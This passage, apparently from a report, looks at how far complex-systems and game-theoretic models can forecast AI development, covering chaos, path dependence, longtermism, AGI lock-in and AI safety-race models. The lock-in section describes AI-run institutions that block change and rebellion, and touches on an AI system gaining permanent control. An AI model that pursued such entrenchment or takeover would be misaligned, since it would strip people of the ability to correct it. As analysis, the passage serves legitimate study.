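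These figures show that a manager who relied on the signals would have been wrong most of the time. They do not refute Scheffer's theory, because many of the abrupt changes may not have been tipping points of the kind it describes. The signals are more promising where there are other reasons to expect a threshold and where measurements are frequent, but data on AI companies rarely meet either condition.

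### Why complete data may not be enough

In the Music Lab experiment, which the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in *Science* in 2006, about 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were assigned at random to one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with the same songs, no downloads and similar visitors, so the sociologists could observe the same history happening several times, which is normally impossible.

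Different songs became hits in different worlds. A song called "Lockdown" came first in one world and 40th in another, and ranked 26th among visitors who couldn't see other people's choices. Quality still mattered, since the songs those independent visitors liked best rarely did badly and the ones they liked least rarely did well. But a song in their top five had only about a 50% chance of reaching the top five in a given world. When the researchers made popularity more prominent by listing the songs in order of downloads, the hits became bigger and harder to predict.

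The experiment resembles Arthur's model of two technologies, in which a chance early lead attracts later buyers. It also distinguishes forecasts that fail for lack of information from those that fail because of chance. Better data about the songs or the listeners' tastes would help with the first kind. But the eight worlds had the same songs and the same mix of tastes, so even someone who knew both perfectly could not have named the winner in each. That person could still have estimated probabilities, such as a good song's chance of reaching the top five, and improved the estimates once early downloads came in.

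Music Lab was an artificial market with little at stake, but success has also been hard to predict on real social media. In 2016 Travis Martin, Watts and colleagues tried to predict how widely Twitter posts would spread. They had detailed information on the users, the content and past successes, yet their best models explained less than half of the variation.

Even a contest between two players can be unpredictable. Farmer describes simulations he made with the physicist Tobias Galla, in which two players learn to play a game with many possible moves. When the players' interests conflict and they give weight to moves from long ago, their strategies usually never settle. The players favour some moves for a long period, then suddenly switch, and for practical purposes their behaviour is random. They learn by trial and error and do not reason about each other, so the result may not apply to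 governments or AI companies. But it casts doubt on the assumption that a race between AI developers must be easy to forecast if there are only a few of them.

### Simulated people who run on language models

Some modellers now replace the fixed rules of an agent-based model with a language model, which is given a description of a person and generates that person's behaviour. This avoids writing the rules by hand but makes validation harder. Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg reviewed such simulations in 2025 and concluded that validation was their central weakness. Many studies relied on people's impressions of whether the agents behaved believably. Even the more rigorous tests did not establish that a simulation represented the social process it was meant to explain.

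Joon Sung Park and colleagues ran one of the more careful tests in 2024. They interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each, then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer survey questions as that person would. Because people do not always repeat their own answers, the researchers surveyed the participants again two weeks later and used their consistency as the standard. The model matched participants' answers 85 per cent as well as the participants matched their own. When the model received only facts such as age, sex and political views, it scored 71 per cent on the same measure.

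That is a real improvement over a sensible alternative. But the result is about how people answer questions on their own, whereas a model of a complex system has to predict what happens when people react to one another. In Music Lab, knowing what every visitor would choose alone was not enough to predict which songs would become hits.

Tests on past events can also mislead when a simulation uses a language model. The model's training data may include accounts of the election or financial crisis being simulated, so the simulation may reproduce the event from those accounts instead of predicting it. Modellers can avoid this by testing on events that happened after training ended, or on experiments with unpublished results. They should also ask the same language model directly what will happen, because if its answer is as accurate as the simulation's, simulating a society has not improved the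 forecast.

### Trend lines for AI progress

People who forecast AI progress mostly extrapolate trends. They plot a quantity such as computing power or a test score over time, fit a line, and extend it. The method takes little work, its assumptions are visible, and anyone can check its forecasts later. The Austrian results show that such a simple rule can be hard to beat. No complex-systems model of AI development has a comparable record of published forecasts.

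Extending a past trend gives a poor forecast when the trend changes. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the computing power used to train leading AI systems doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. Someone who extended the old trend from 2010 to 2020 would have expected a 64-fold increase, but at the new rate the increase was about a million-fold.

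Forecasters can also be too quick to conclude that a trend has changed. In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. At that rate, it would have grown almost 18,000-fold over the next four years, compared with 256-fold if it doubled every six months. The six-month estimate has proved more accurate and is close to the growth rate that Kolt and colleagues report for 2010 to 2024.

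Even a correct trend in computing power does not predict how AI will affect an economy or a government. A trend in AI test scores comes closer, but it has to flatten as scores approach 100 per cent, whatever happens to the underlying ability. A complex-systems model could improve on a trend line if it explained why the trend might bend, for example because chip factories cannot expand fast enough or investors lose patience. It would count as a success only if it identified the bend before the trend line's users saw it in the data.

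### Ranking policies

Governments often need to know which policy works better more than they need an accurate forecast. They can sometimes learn this from a biased model, but not from a trend line. Suppose a model predicts growth of 5 per cent with a tax cut and 6 per cent with public investment, while the true figures would be 1.3 and 2.3. Both forecasts are wrong by 3.7 points, the size of Jaraiz's average error for Germany, but the model still ranks the policies correctly because the two errors are equal. If the error were 3.7 points for the tax cut and only 2 for public investment, the model would predict 5 and 4.3 and rank the policies in the wrong order.

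A good forecasting record cannot show which of these cases applies, because only one of the policies ever happens. Poledna and colleagues used their model to estimate the effects of Austria's lockdown, and their results agreed closely with those of the country's main forecasting institutions. That agreement is reassuring about the forecast, but it does not show what would have happened under a shorter lockdown. Jaraiz fed the pandemic into his model as a shock, and it produced a fall of 4.6 per cent in the first year, compared with an actual fall of 6.6 per cent. The model got the direction and rough size right, but this did not test how well it could compare different responses.

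Modellers could test a ranking of policies on places that were similar until one of them changed its policy. They could publish the predicted difference in advance, then compare it with the actual one. Where the stakes are low enough, they could instead run randomised experiments like Music Lab. Differences between national AI laws may allow the first kind of test, at least for harms that are common enough to count.

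## Whether present choices shape the distant future

Comparisons between countries can show what a policy does within a few years. Many people who work on AI risk care about effects over centuries, which is too long to wait for results. They need some reason to think that a choice made today will have lasting effects, and that people today can foresee whether those effects will be good or bad.

### How small errors grow

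The meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered by accident how quickly foresight can fail, as Motter and Campbell recount in *Chaos at Fifty* (2013). Around 1960, he was simulating weather with a 12-variable model. To repeat part of a run, he typed in numbers from a printout that showed only three decimal places. The new results matched the original ones at first, but then the differences doubled about every four simulated days. After about two months of simulated weather, the new figures looked nothing like the originals.

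A rounding error of 0.0005 in a variable with a range of about 1 has to double 11 times to become as large as that range. At four days per doubling, that takes 44 days, which agrees with Lorenz's recollection that all resemblance disappeared in the second month.

His model contained no randomness, so identical starting numbers would always have produced identical weather. The trouble was its sensitive dependence on initial conditions, the defining property of chaos. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) gives a formula for how far ahead a forecast remains useful. This horizon is *d* × log₂(*ε*/*δ*), where *d* is the time in which an error doubles, *δ* is the initial error and *ε* is the largest acceptable error. If errors double every two years and the largest acceptable error is 100 per cent, the horizons are as follows.

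| Initial error | Years until the error reaches 100% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 |
| 1% | 13.3 |
| 0.1% | 19.9 |
| 0.01% | 26.6 |

If forecast errors double every two years, each tenfold improvement in measuring the starting conditions extends the forecast by 6.6 years. Forecasting a century ahead would require an initial error of about one part in a thousand trillion. The two-year doubling time is an assumption, since nobody has measured one for a society or for the AI industry.

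In the atmosphere, small errors also grow faster than large ones. According to *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026), researchers have estimated that errors in large weather patterns double in about five days, but errors at the scale of a thunderstorm double within minutes. This can limit how far ahead the weather can be forecast, however precise the measurements. Suppose an error takes five days to grow from 50 to 100 per cent, two and a half days to grow from 25 to 50, and half as much time for each smaller doubling. However small the error is at the start, it will reach 100 per cent within ten days. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) cites estimates of 7, 10 and about 14 days for the limit in the real atmosphere.

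Lorenz (1963) was more cautious about the atmosphere, writing in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* that the limit could be "a few days or a few centuries". He also noted that the statistics of turbulent flow are often regular even when its details are not. Similarly, average attendance in Arthur's bar model is predictable, but attendance on a given night is not. A policy that shifts an average may therefore have a foreseeable effect long after its influence on particular events becomes impossible to trace.

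### Systems that settle down

Some systems settle into a lasting state instead. Motter and Campbell describe a pendulum that a regular force keeps moving against strong friction. It ends up rotating either clockwise or anticlockwise, and each direction has its own basin of attraction, the set of starting positions and speeds that lead to it. A push that leaves the pendulum in the same basin has no lasting effect, while one that moves it into the other basin permanently reverses its rotation. The boundary between the basins is so intricate that a tiny difference decides the direction when the pendulum is close to it. A light push is enough to change the direction there, but its result is also hardest to predict.

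Similarly, new railway lines nearly always adopted the track gauge of the lines they connected to, even when engineers preferred another, as *Path Dependence* explains. The most famous example is the QWERTY keyboard, which David (1985) called "the wrong system" in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*.

Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, rearranged the keys of his typewriter by trial and error to stop its typebars from jamming, and sold the manufacturing rights to Remington in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Touch typing arrived late in that decade, and its first users learned it on Remington's keyboard. Typists then had a reason to learn the layout most offices owned, and the more typists learned it, the more reason offices had to buy it. This is the feedback in Arthur's model of competing technologies. Changing the keys on a new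 machine was cheaper than retraining typists, so rival manufacturers switched to QWERTY. David thought the industry had locked in to QWERTY by the mid-1890s. As evidence that it had chosen badly, he cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's layout paid for itself within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. Their later article in Reason, *Typing Errors* (1996), describes how they tracked down a copy of the Navy study after several national libraries had failed to find one. In the study, 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak machines became 75 per cent faster, while 18 who retrained on QWERTY became 28 per cent faster. But the experimenters measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of its first four tests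 to the average of its last four. Averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, reportedly ran the experiment himself.

The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak's advantage at about 2 to 6 per cent. If the true figure is 5 per cent and retraining takes 83 hours, as it did for the Navy's Dvorak group, a typist needs more than 1,700 hours of typing to recover the time. A slightly worse standard can therefore last because the small gain from switching takes so long to make up for the retraining.

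Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, disputes that the layout was an accident. On an early Remington, typebars were likely to jam when two neighbouring ones struck in quick succession. Kay counted how often this risk would arise for someone typing *A Tale of Two Cities*. With QWERTY it was about once every 860 words, compared with once every 27 for Dvorak's layout and once every 14 for an alphabetical one.

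Both sides accept that keyboards today still follow a design from the 1870s, but they disagree about whether anyone is much worse off as a result. Sholes's influence lasted, but its long-run value was not foreseeable. He solved a problem that later machines did not have, and he could not have known that people would use his layout on computers.

### Do historical events have effects centuries later?

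Economists chose the QWERTY keyboard as an example because it had lasted, so it is weak evidence of how often choices persist. Many economists have tried to measure persistence more systematically. According to the best-known studies, the slave trade still holds back African economies, colonial boundaries still cause poverty in Peru, and German towns with medieval pogroms were more antisemitic under the Nazis.

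Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, think that most of these studies overstate how much their data can show. Neighbouring places resemble one another, so a hundred towns provide less information than a hundred independent cases. To demonstrate the problem, Conley and Kelly invented data for 250 towns, with a "historical" variable and an unrelated "modern" one. The resemblance between neighbours made the average of these 250 towns only about as precise as an average of 12 independent ones. Researchers usually call a result significant if the estimated effect is more than about twice its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. Unrelated data should pass that test 5 per cent of the time. Without a correction for geography, they passed it 38 per cent of the time, and in 8 per cent of trials the effect appeared to be more than four times its standard error.

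Conley and Kelly then reanalysed one main result from each of 30 studies in leading journals. When they added simple controls for geographical trends, 11 results were no longer significant. When they also corrected for the similarity of neighbouring places, only two were significant at the 5 per cent level and two more at the 10 per cent level. Kelly had already found in *Understanding Persistence* that effect sizes in 25 such studies typically fell by more than half after basic checks.

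These results do not show that history's effects fade. Conley and Kelly stress that an insignificant result may simply be imprecise, and that they tested one regression from each study without judging the historical scholarship behind it. But people who expect today's AI policies to matter in 300 years cannot rely on this literature. Even a well-measured effect would show only that an event had lasting consequences, not that anyone at the time could have predicted them.

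### Cluelessness

The philosopher Hilary Greaves examined what this means for ethics in her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*. Almost any act has unforeseeable effects. If someone helps an elderly man across a road, the drivers who wait for him get home slightly later, which could change when they conceive a child, and so which child is born. That child might become a tyrant or cure a disease. Greaves thinks such cases are not a problem, because there is no more reason to expect a tyrant if the person helps than if they walk past. The unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation, so the person can decide based on the foreseeable benefit.

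Other choices are harder to assess because people have real reasons to expect both large long-term benefits and large long-term harms. For instance, saving children's lives in a poor country may change the size of its population, which could help or harm later generations. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. The reasons on each side differ, so nobody can assume that they cancel out.

Suppose a programme has a direct benefit of 10 and will later have an effect of either +1,000 or −1,000. The expected total is 30 if the probability of the good effect is 51 per cent, and −10 if it is 49 per cent. A donor who cannot tell which probability is right does not know whether the programme does more good than harm on expectation.

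Funding AI safety research can raise the same difficulty. It might prevent a disaster, or it might make dangerous systems reliable enough that companies deploy them sooner. But complex cluelessness does not affect every choice equally. If the later effect in the example were only ±10, the programme would be worthwhile at any probability above zero.

### How fast later events undo an effect

In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) models part of the problem mathematically. Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions might affect the very long-run future. Tarsney asks whether this view still holds if effects are harder to predict the further ahead they lie.

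The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* describes two ways of spending $1 million that Tarsney compares. Public health programmes in developing countries would give people an expected 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Research on preventing pandemics would very slightly reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. The benefit of this research could last indefinitely, but a later event might cancel it, such as a different catastrophe that destroys the civilisation the research had saved. Tarsney calls these exogenous nullifying events, and the key quantity in his model is *r*, the rate at which they occur.

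If a civilisation is worth *v* a year and the research raises the probability that it survives by *p*, the expected benefit is *pv*/*r*. With purely illustrative values of 8 billion healthy years for *v* and one in a billion for *p*, the research is worth 8 healthy years in its first year and 8/*r* healthy years in total.

| Chance per year that an event undoes the effect (*r*) | Average time the effect lasts | Expected healthy years |
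|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 800 |
| 0.08% | 1,250 years | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 80,000 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 years | 800,000 |

The research is better than public health only if *r* is below 0.08 per cent a year. Tarsney also considers the possibility that civilisation spreads through space, which would make *r* matter even more. If civilisation's value grew with the cube of time, an *r* ten times lower would make the benefit 10,000 times larger.

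Nobody knows *r*, and the lowest possible values weigh heavily in the average. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that *r* is 1 per cent and a 1 per cent chance that it is 0.001 per cent. The expected benefit of the research is then about 8,800 healthy years, of which 91 per cent comes from the unlikely case. If the probability of that case rises from 1 to 1.2 per cent, the research has a higher expected benefit than public health.

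Tarsney's conclusion is mixed for this sort of reason. The case for longtermism looks robust for people who maximise expected value and are willing to base their choices on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, but for others it may depend on plausible but far from obvious claims about the world. Tarsney also assumes that the research makes a catastrophe less likely, so the model does not resolve Greaves's harder cases, in which even the direction of the effect is unclear.

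### Could AI make institutions last?

Advanced AI could lower *r* for some choices. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can, would make it technically feasible for an institution to pursue fixed goals for millions of years or longer. This lock-in would be much stronger than that of the QWERTY keyboard, because the institution would actively prevent change. People keep QWERTY because few of them gain much by switching.

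The argument has three parts. The first is that computers can preserve information almost perfectly. If each of three copies of a record has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of damage in a year, and a computer restores any damaged copy from the other two, the yearly chance of losing the majority is about three in a million. Five copies reduce it to about one in a hundred million. The second is that AI systems could carry out the recorded intentions without ageing, dying or handing over to successors with other ideas. The third is that an institution with enough power, or with the support of most of the world's powers, could prevent rebellion and foreign intervention.

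All three have to hold, because the rates of different threats add up. Suppose that new leaders reverse a regime's policy once in 50 years on average, that social change undermines the policy once in 100, and that rebels and foreign powers each overthrow the regime once in 200. The combined rate is 4 per cent a year, so the policy lasts 25 years on average. If AI removed the problems of succession and social change, the policy would still last only 100 years on average. To last a million years, it would need a combined rate of one in a million a year, and better record-keeping alone would do little to bring the rate that low.

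Holden Karnofsky's argument that this could be the most important century in history relies partly on lock-in, which he called a weak point in *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in* on Cold Takes. He described his discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and had only informal notes by Riedel to support it. The 2022 report is much more thorough, but it concerns a technology that does not exist, so there is no record of such institutions to check it against.

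Competition seriously challenges the third part. If several AI-run states remained, each could threaten the others, and a state that refused to change its goals might lose to one that adapted. Finnveden and colleagues' strongest case therefore needs either one dominant power or a lasting agreement among several. AI might also speed up technological change, which could create new threats faster than an institution could handle them.

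Preserving a goal also does not settle how to apply it. A constitution could be copied perfectly and still leave open how to treat a kind of mind its writers never imagined, and Holland expected complex adaptive systems to keep producing such novelty. An AI system that remembered the founders' reasoning in detail could apply it to new cases, but two systems that started with the same text might still reach different conclusions.

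Chaos is a weaker objection, because a powerful institution could correct deviations without forecasting them, just as a thermostat keeps a room near 20 degrees although nobody can predict how the air will move. Small events could still affect whether anyone builds such an institution and what goals it has. Lock-in would make early choices matter enormously, but people would still have to work out which choices lead to good goals.

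### Long-term decisions that need little foresight

These limits matter least for decisions to avoid an irreversible outcome. A government trying to prevent human extinction does not need to know how later generations will live, and may not need to know how many people they will include. Even if *r* is 1 per cent, the pandemic research matches public health if it cuts the risk by one in 80 million instead of one in a billion. The case then depends on how well the research works, which people can study now. The same reasoning supports preventing any one company, state or AI system from gaining permanent control, since people who do not know which values are best have good reason to keep the ability to correct them.

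Influencing a standard or an institution before it settles can also make sense, because it is easier to change then. Greaves's problem is serious here, since a mistake could last as long as a success. People who are confident that one option is better should act early. Others can try to keep switching easy, for example by requiring AI companies to let customers move their data to a competitor.

A plan that depends on a particular sequence of events in fifty years has much less support. Planners can avoid depending on one by measuring again and revising the plan. If an error doubles every two years but planners cut it back to 1 per cent at each two-yearly review, it never exceeds 2 per cent. This works only for mistakes that people can still reverse, and only while later planners keep up the reviews. A policy with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each ten-yearly change of leadership has about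 a 35 per cent chance of lasting a century.

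## What models of an AI race say about coordination

A plan to slow AI down needs leaders who keep renewing it and rival developers who all follow it at the same time, even though each developer may gain by breaking it. Modellers have studied this problem mostly with game theory. They describe each developer with a few numbers and work out how much safety work it would do. Their advice depends heavily on whose losses they count and on what they assume the rivals know about one another.

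### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster. When *µ* is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety level do.

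A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. In the first case, teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. They all choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its level by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it now carries an extra risk of *ε*, so it loses *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety.

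If all the teams know everyone's capabilities, only the gap Δ between the two most capable teams matters. The runner-up can overtake only by setting its safety level more than Δ below the leader's level *s*. Its expected payoff would then be about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader sets *s* at Δ/*e*. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and it causes a disaster 70 per cent of the time.

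These are the probabilities of disaster when *µ* is 2, worked out from the paper's formulas:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More rivals raise the danger because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer the consequences of its own neglect of safety. When capabilities are public, more teams also mean a smaller average gap in capability between the best two, 0.33 with five teams compared with 0.67 with two. Information raises the danger because a leader who learns that a rival is just behind has to give up nearly all its precautions to stay ahead, whereas a team with no information chooses a level of precaution suited to an average race.

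There are exceptions. Public information can be safer than private information when capability matters little and enmity is low. With two teams and both *µ* and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent if everyone's capability is public and 78 per cent if each team knows only its own. Adding teams can also lower the risk when capability matters a lot. With *µ* at 5, *e* at 0.5 and private information, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

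Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, sharing discoveries and building trust between nations. In their model, however, teams choose a safety level once, without seeing the others' choices, and cannot make agreements. The harmful information in the model is about capability, so the result is not an argument against letting rivals inspect safety work. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a first step consistent with this distinction, in which laboratories disclose how they govern themselves but not what their systems can do.

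### Developers who copy whoever does best

The teams in that model calculate their best strategy, whereas *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which developers copy whoever is doing well. A safe developer needs *W* rounds to finish the race. An unsafe one skips the safety work, which saves a cost *c* each round and makes it *s* times as fast (*s* now stands for speed). The first to finish gets a prize *B*, and in every round the developers also divide a market worth *b* in proportion to their speed. A developer that is always unsafe has a probability *p*, the disaster risk, of losing everything it has earned.

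With *W* = 100, *B* = 10,000, *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5, two safe developers tie, and each earns 51 a round from half the prize (50) plus half the market (2) minus the safety cost (1). An unsafe developer facing a safe one wins the whole prize in two thirds of the time, which is worth 150 a round, and earns another 2.4 from the market. It keeps this only if no disaster happens, so with a disaster risk of 0.6 its expected payoff is 0.4 × 152.4, or 61.0. The safe developer earns 1.6 from the market minus the safety cost of 1, or 0.6. The table shows what the developer in each row earns per round.

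| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe developer | 61.0 | 30.8 |

An unsafe developer earns more than a safe one, whatever its rival does. If half of a large population is safe, safe developers earn 25.8 on average and unsafe ones 45.9. When two developers compare results, one copies the other with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*βd*)), where *d* is how much more the other earns and *β* is the strength of imitation. With *β* at 0.1, a safe developer copies an unsafe one 88 per cent of the time, and an unsafe developer copies a safe one 12 per cent of the time. Unsafe development therefore spreads until nearly every developer is unsafe and earns 30.8, although each would earn 51 if all were safe.

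Other levels of risk give different results:

| Disaster risk | Payoff if all are safe | Payoff if all are unsafe | What spreads from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51 | 61.6 | Unsafe |
| 0.6 | 51 | 30.8 | Unsafe |
| 0.7 | 51 | 23.1 | Unsafe |
| 0.9 | 51 | 7.7 | Safe |

Han and colleagues put the boundaries at risks of 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), which are 0.33 and 0.78 here. Between them, a regulator who enforced safety would make developers better off. Above 0.78, developers choose safety without enforcement. Below 0.33, enforcement only slows useful work, and at a risk of 0.2 it would lower each developer's payoff by 10.6 a round.

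The row for 0.7 shows a different kind of problem. A lone unsafe developer among safe ones would earn only 0.3 × 152.4, or 45.7, so nobody gains by being unsafe once everyone else is safe. But safety spreads only if more than about 81 per cent of developers are already safe. Developers in this situation need confidence in one another more than they need punishment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In Han and colleagues' model with these numbers, self-interest can sustain such an agreement if the disaster risk is above about 0.67 and nearly everyone joins.

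### Whose losses the model counts

The advice to leave low-risk races alone depends on counting only the developers' payoffs. Han and colleagues reached similar conclusions for short races when they modelled a disaster that hurts everyone in the race, but that version also leaves out harm to the public. At a disaster risk of 0.2, unsafe development earns each developer 10.6 more than safe development. If a disaster also harms outsiders by an amount *H*, the expected harm to them is 0.2 × *H* per developer, so society would prefer safety once *H* is above 53. That threshold is only slightly higher than a safe developer's own payoff of 51. The advice may suit products whose failures mainly ruin the company that sells them, but not a technology that could kill bystanders.

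If the race takes a million rounds, the prize is worth almost nothing per round, so developers compete for the market instead. Suppose the disaster risk is 0.2, and inspectors catch unsafe developers half the time and keep their products off the market for that round. An unsafe developer facing a safe one then earns slightly less than 1, while the safe one earns 1.8. Everyone therefore becomes safe and earns about 1, though they would earn 1.2 if all were unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in such a race, but this conclusion has the same weakness.

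A long race with a small prize and a short race with a huge one therefore call for opposite policies, and companies today may be in both at once. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that most existing models assume the winner takes everything, which may not hold for AI development. Even a little sharing can change the result. Suppose the winner in the case with a disaster risk of 0.6 had to give the loser one sixth of the prize. An unsafe developer facing a safe one would then earn 0.4 × 127.4, just under 51, and would no longer gain by cutting safety. An already unsafe industry would still need help to change, because a single safe developer would lose to everyone else.

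The number of rivals has much the same effect as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In a short race among many developers, at least one is likely to be unsafe and win, so regulation is necessary over a wider range of risks, and there is no longer a range where developers become safe without it.

### Networks, pledges and regulators

Real developers compete with and copy some developers more than others. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos et al., 2020) models this by placing between 100 and 1,024 simulated developers on networks. A square grid, where every developer has the same small number of neighbours, hardly changed the outcome. Scale-free networks, where a few developers have far more connections than the rest, reduced unsafe development at almost every combination of risk and speed. Cimpeanu and colleagues infer that a regulator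 might influence a whole industry by working on a small, well-connected minority. This result is harder to apply to the most advanced AI, because only a handful of companies develop it and there is no large group of others to copy the best-connected ones.

Regulators who do not know the disaster risk may punish risk-taking that is worthwhile. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers who choose whether to sign a safety pledge. Nobody punishes a developer that refuses, but refusing does not bring an easy win, because the signatories who make the scheme work take safety precautions only when racing other signatories. If a signatory cheats, these developers punish it by slowing it down, which also slows them down somewhat.

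Punishment can fail if it slows the punisher too much. Suppose it cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. A punisher that slows from 1 to 0.7 still finishes first, but one that loses a full point stops, and the cheat wins. In the simulations, effective punishment led most developers to sign and act safely when risk was intermediate, while those in low-risk races didn't sign and took risks openly. Where punishment was inefficient, some developers signed and cheated. Results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing, though weaker penalties produced less safety.

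The scheme removes the need to know the risk in advance, but signatories still need a way to detect cheating and an effective penalty for it. A company could hardly cut a rival's speed by two thirds, as in this example, without help from a chip supplier, a court or a government.

*Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) treats regulators as having interests of their own, and users, developers and regulators all adapt to one another. Developers become trustworthy only if regulators have a reason to do their job well. Governments can reward good regulators, which works when the AI is not too risky for its users. Another solution is for users to trust AI only when regulators are effective, which works if regulation is cheap enough. *Trust or Check?* (2026) leaves out regulators and lets users choose how often to check a system they use repeatedly. Stronger punishment again makes safe development more attractive.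 In both models users learn from repeated experience, so the models fit a chatbot that gives bad answers better than a system whose first serious failure is a catastrophe.

### Trying the race on people and language models

Nobody has fitted any of these models to data on real AI developers, and Han and colleagues built theirs in 2019 partly because such data are hard to get. The closest test so far is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), which analysed the choices of 338 volunteers who played a two-player race online. Unsafe moves earned more and advanced a player 1.5 steps instead of 1, but they also increased the chance that a player who won or tied would lose everything, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

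The results supported neither preregistered hypothesis. People played about as unsafely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In exploratory analysis, among players who were level in the race and had just played safe, those whose opponent had just been unsafe had nearly twice the odds of being unsafe next. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Being ahead was associated with safer play in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not clearly in the other (p = 0.113). For players who had just been unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated association was with less safe play.

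The experiment also exposed a problem with the evolutionary approach. With strong imitation, the model predicted 98 per cent unsafe play at a maximum risk of 60 per cent and 2 per cent at 90 per cent. The volunteers' behaviour showed no such drop. Fernández Domingos and Han got a better match by making imitation 200 times weaker. At that strength, a player has a 52 per cent chance of copying someone who earned 10 points more, little more than the 50 per cent expected by chance. The fit is poor support for a theory about copying success, because the model matches the volunteers mainly when success has little influence on whom players copy.

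Language models have played the same game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that over the first five rounds GPT-5-nano played unsafely 17 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 5 33 per cent and the Gemini models between 73 and 83 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54 per cent, but its sequences of moves were distributed differently from people's. In races with three to five players, adding rivals had no consistent effect.

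Pham and colleagues also checked whether a model could follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. Its behaviour also changed when the same rules were presented with a different story. Larger models may well follow the game better, but they ran the full check only on Qwen. Simulated races between language models are therefore weak evidence about real companies until someone shows that the models can follow the game.

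### Pauses and agreements between governments

A pause can also delay a dangerous system by less time than the pause itself lasts. Suppose progress is proportional to computing power, which doubles every year, and that a dangerous system is two years away. If developers stop for the first year but keep installing chips, they resume at twice the original speed and finish about four months late. If they also stop installing chips during that year, they finish a full year late.

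*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) has a more detailed version, in which capability, safety knowledge and computing power all accumulate like stocks in system dynamics. In this model, a twelve-month pause at the start delays the endpoint by only 5.2 months. The model assumes a 75 per cent chance of disaster at full speed, with three quarters of the danger in the second half of the rise in capability. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) instead stops the growth of computing power during the pause it uses for calibration, and takes its 40 per cent risk target from the AI Futures Project's judgement. It describes its numbers as an illustrative scenario, not an estimate from observed outcomes. Such models can show which kind of pause loses most of its effect, but they assume the probabilities of disaster as inputs.

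Governments would also have to want the pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading and a following country that each decide whether to pause or advance until the next review. Each likes best to advance while the other pauses, then to pause together, then to race, and least of all to pause alone. The sizes of these payoffs decide how good verification must be. The following numbers are invented:

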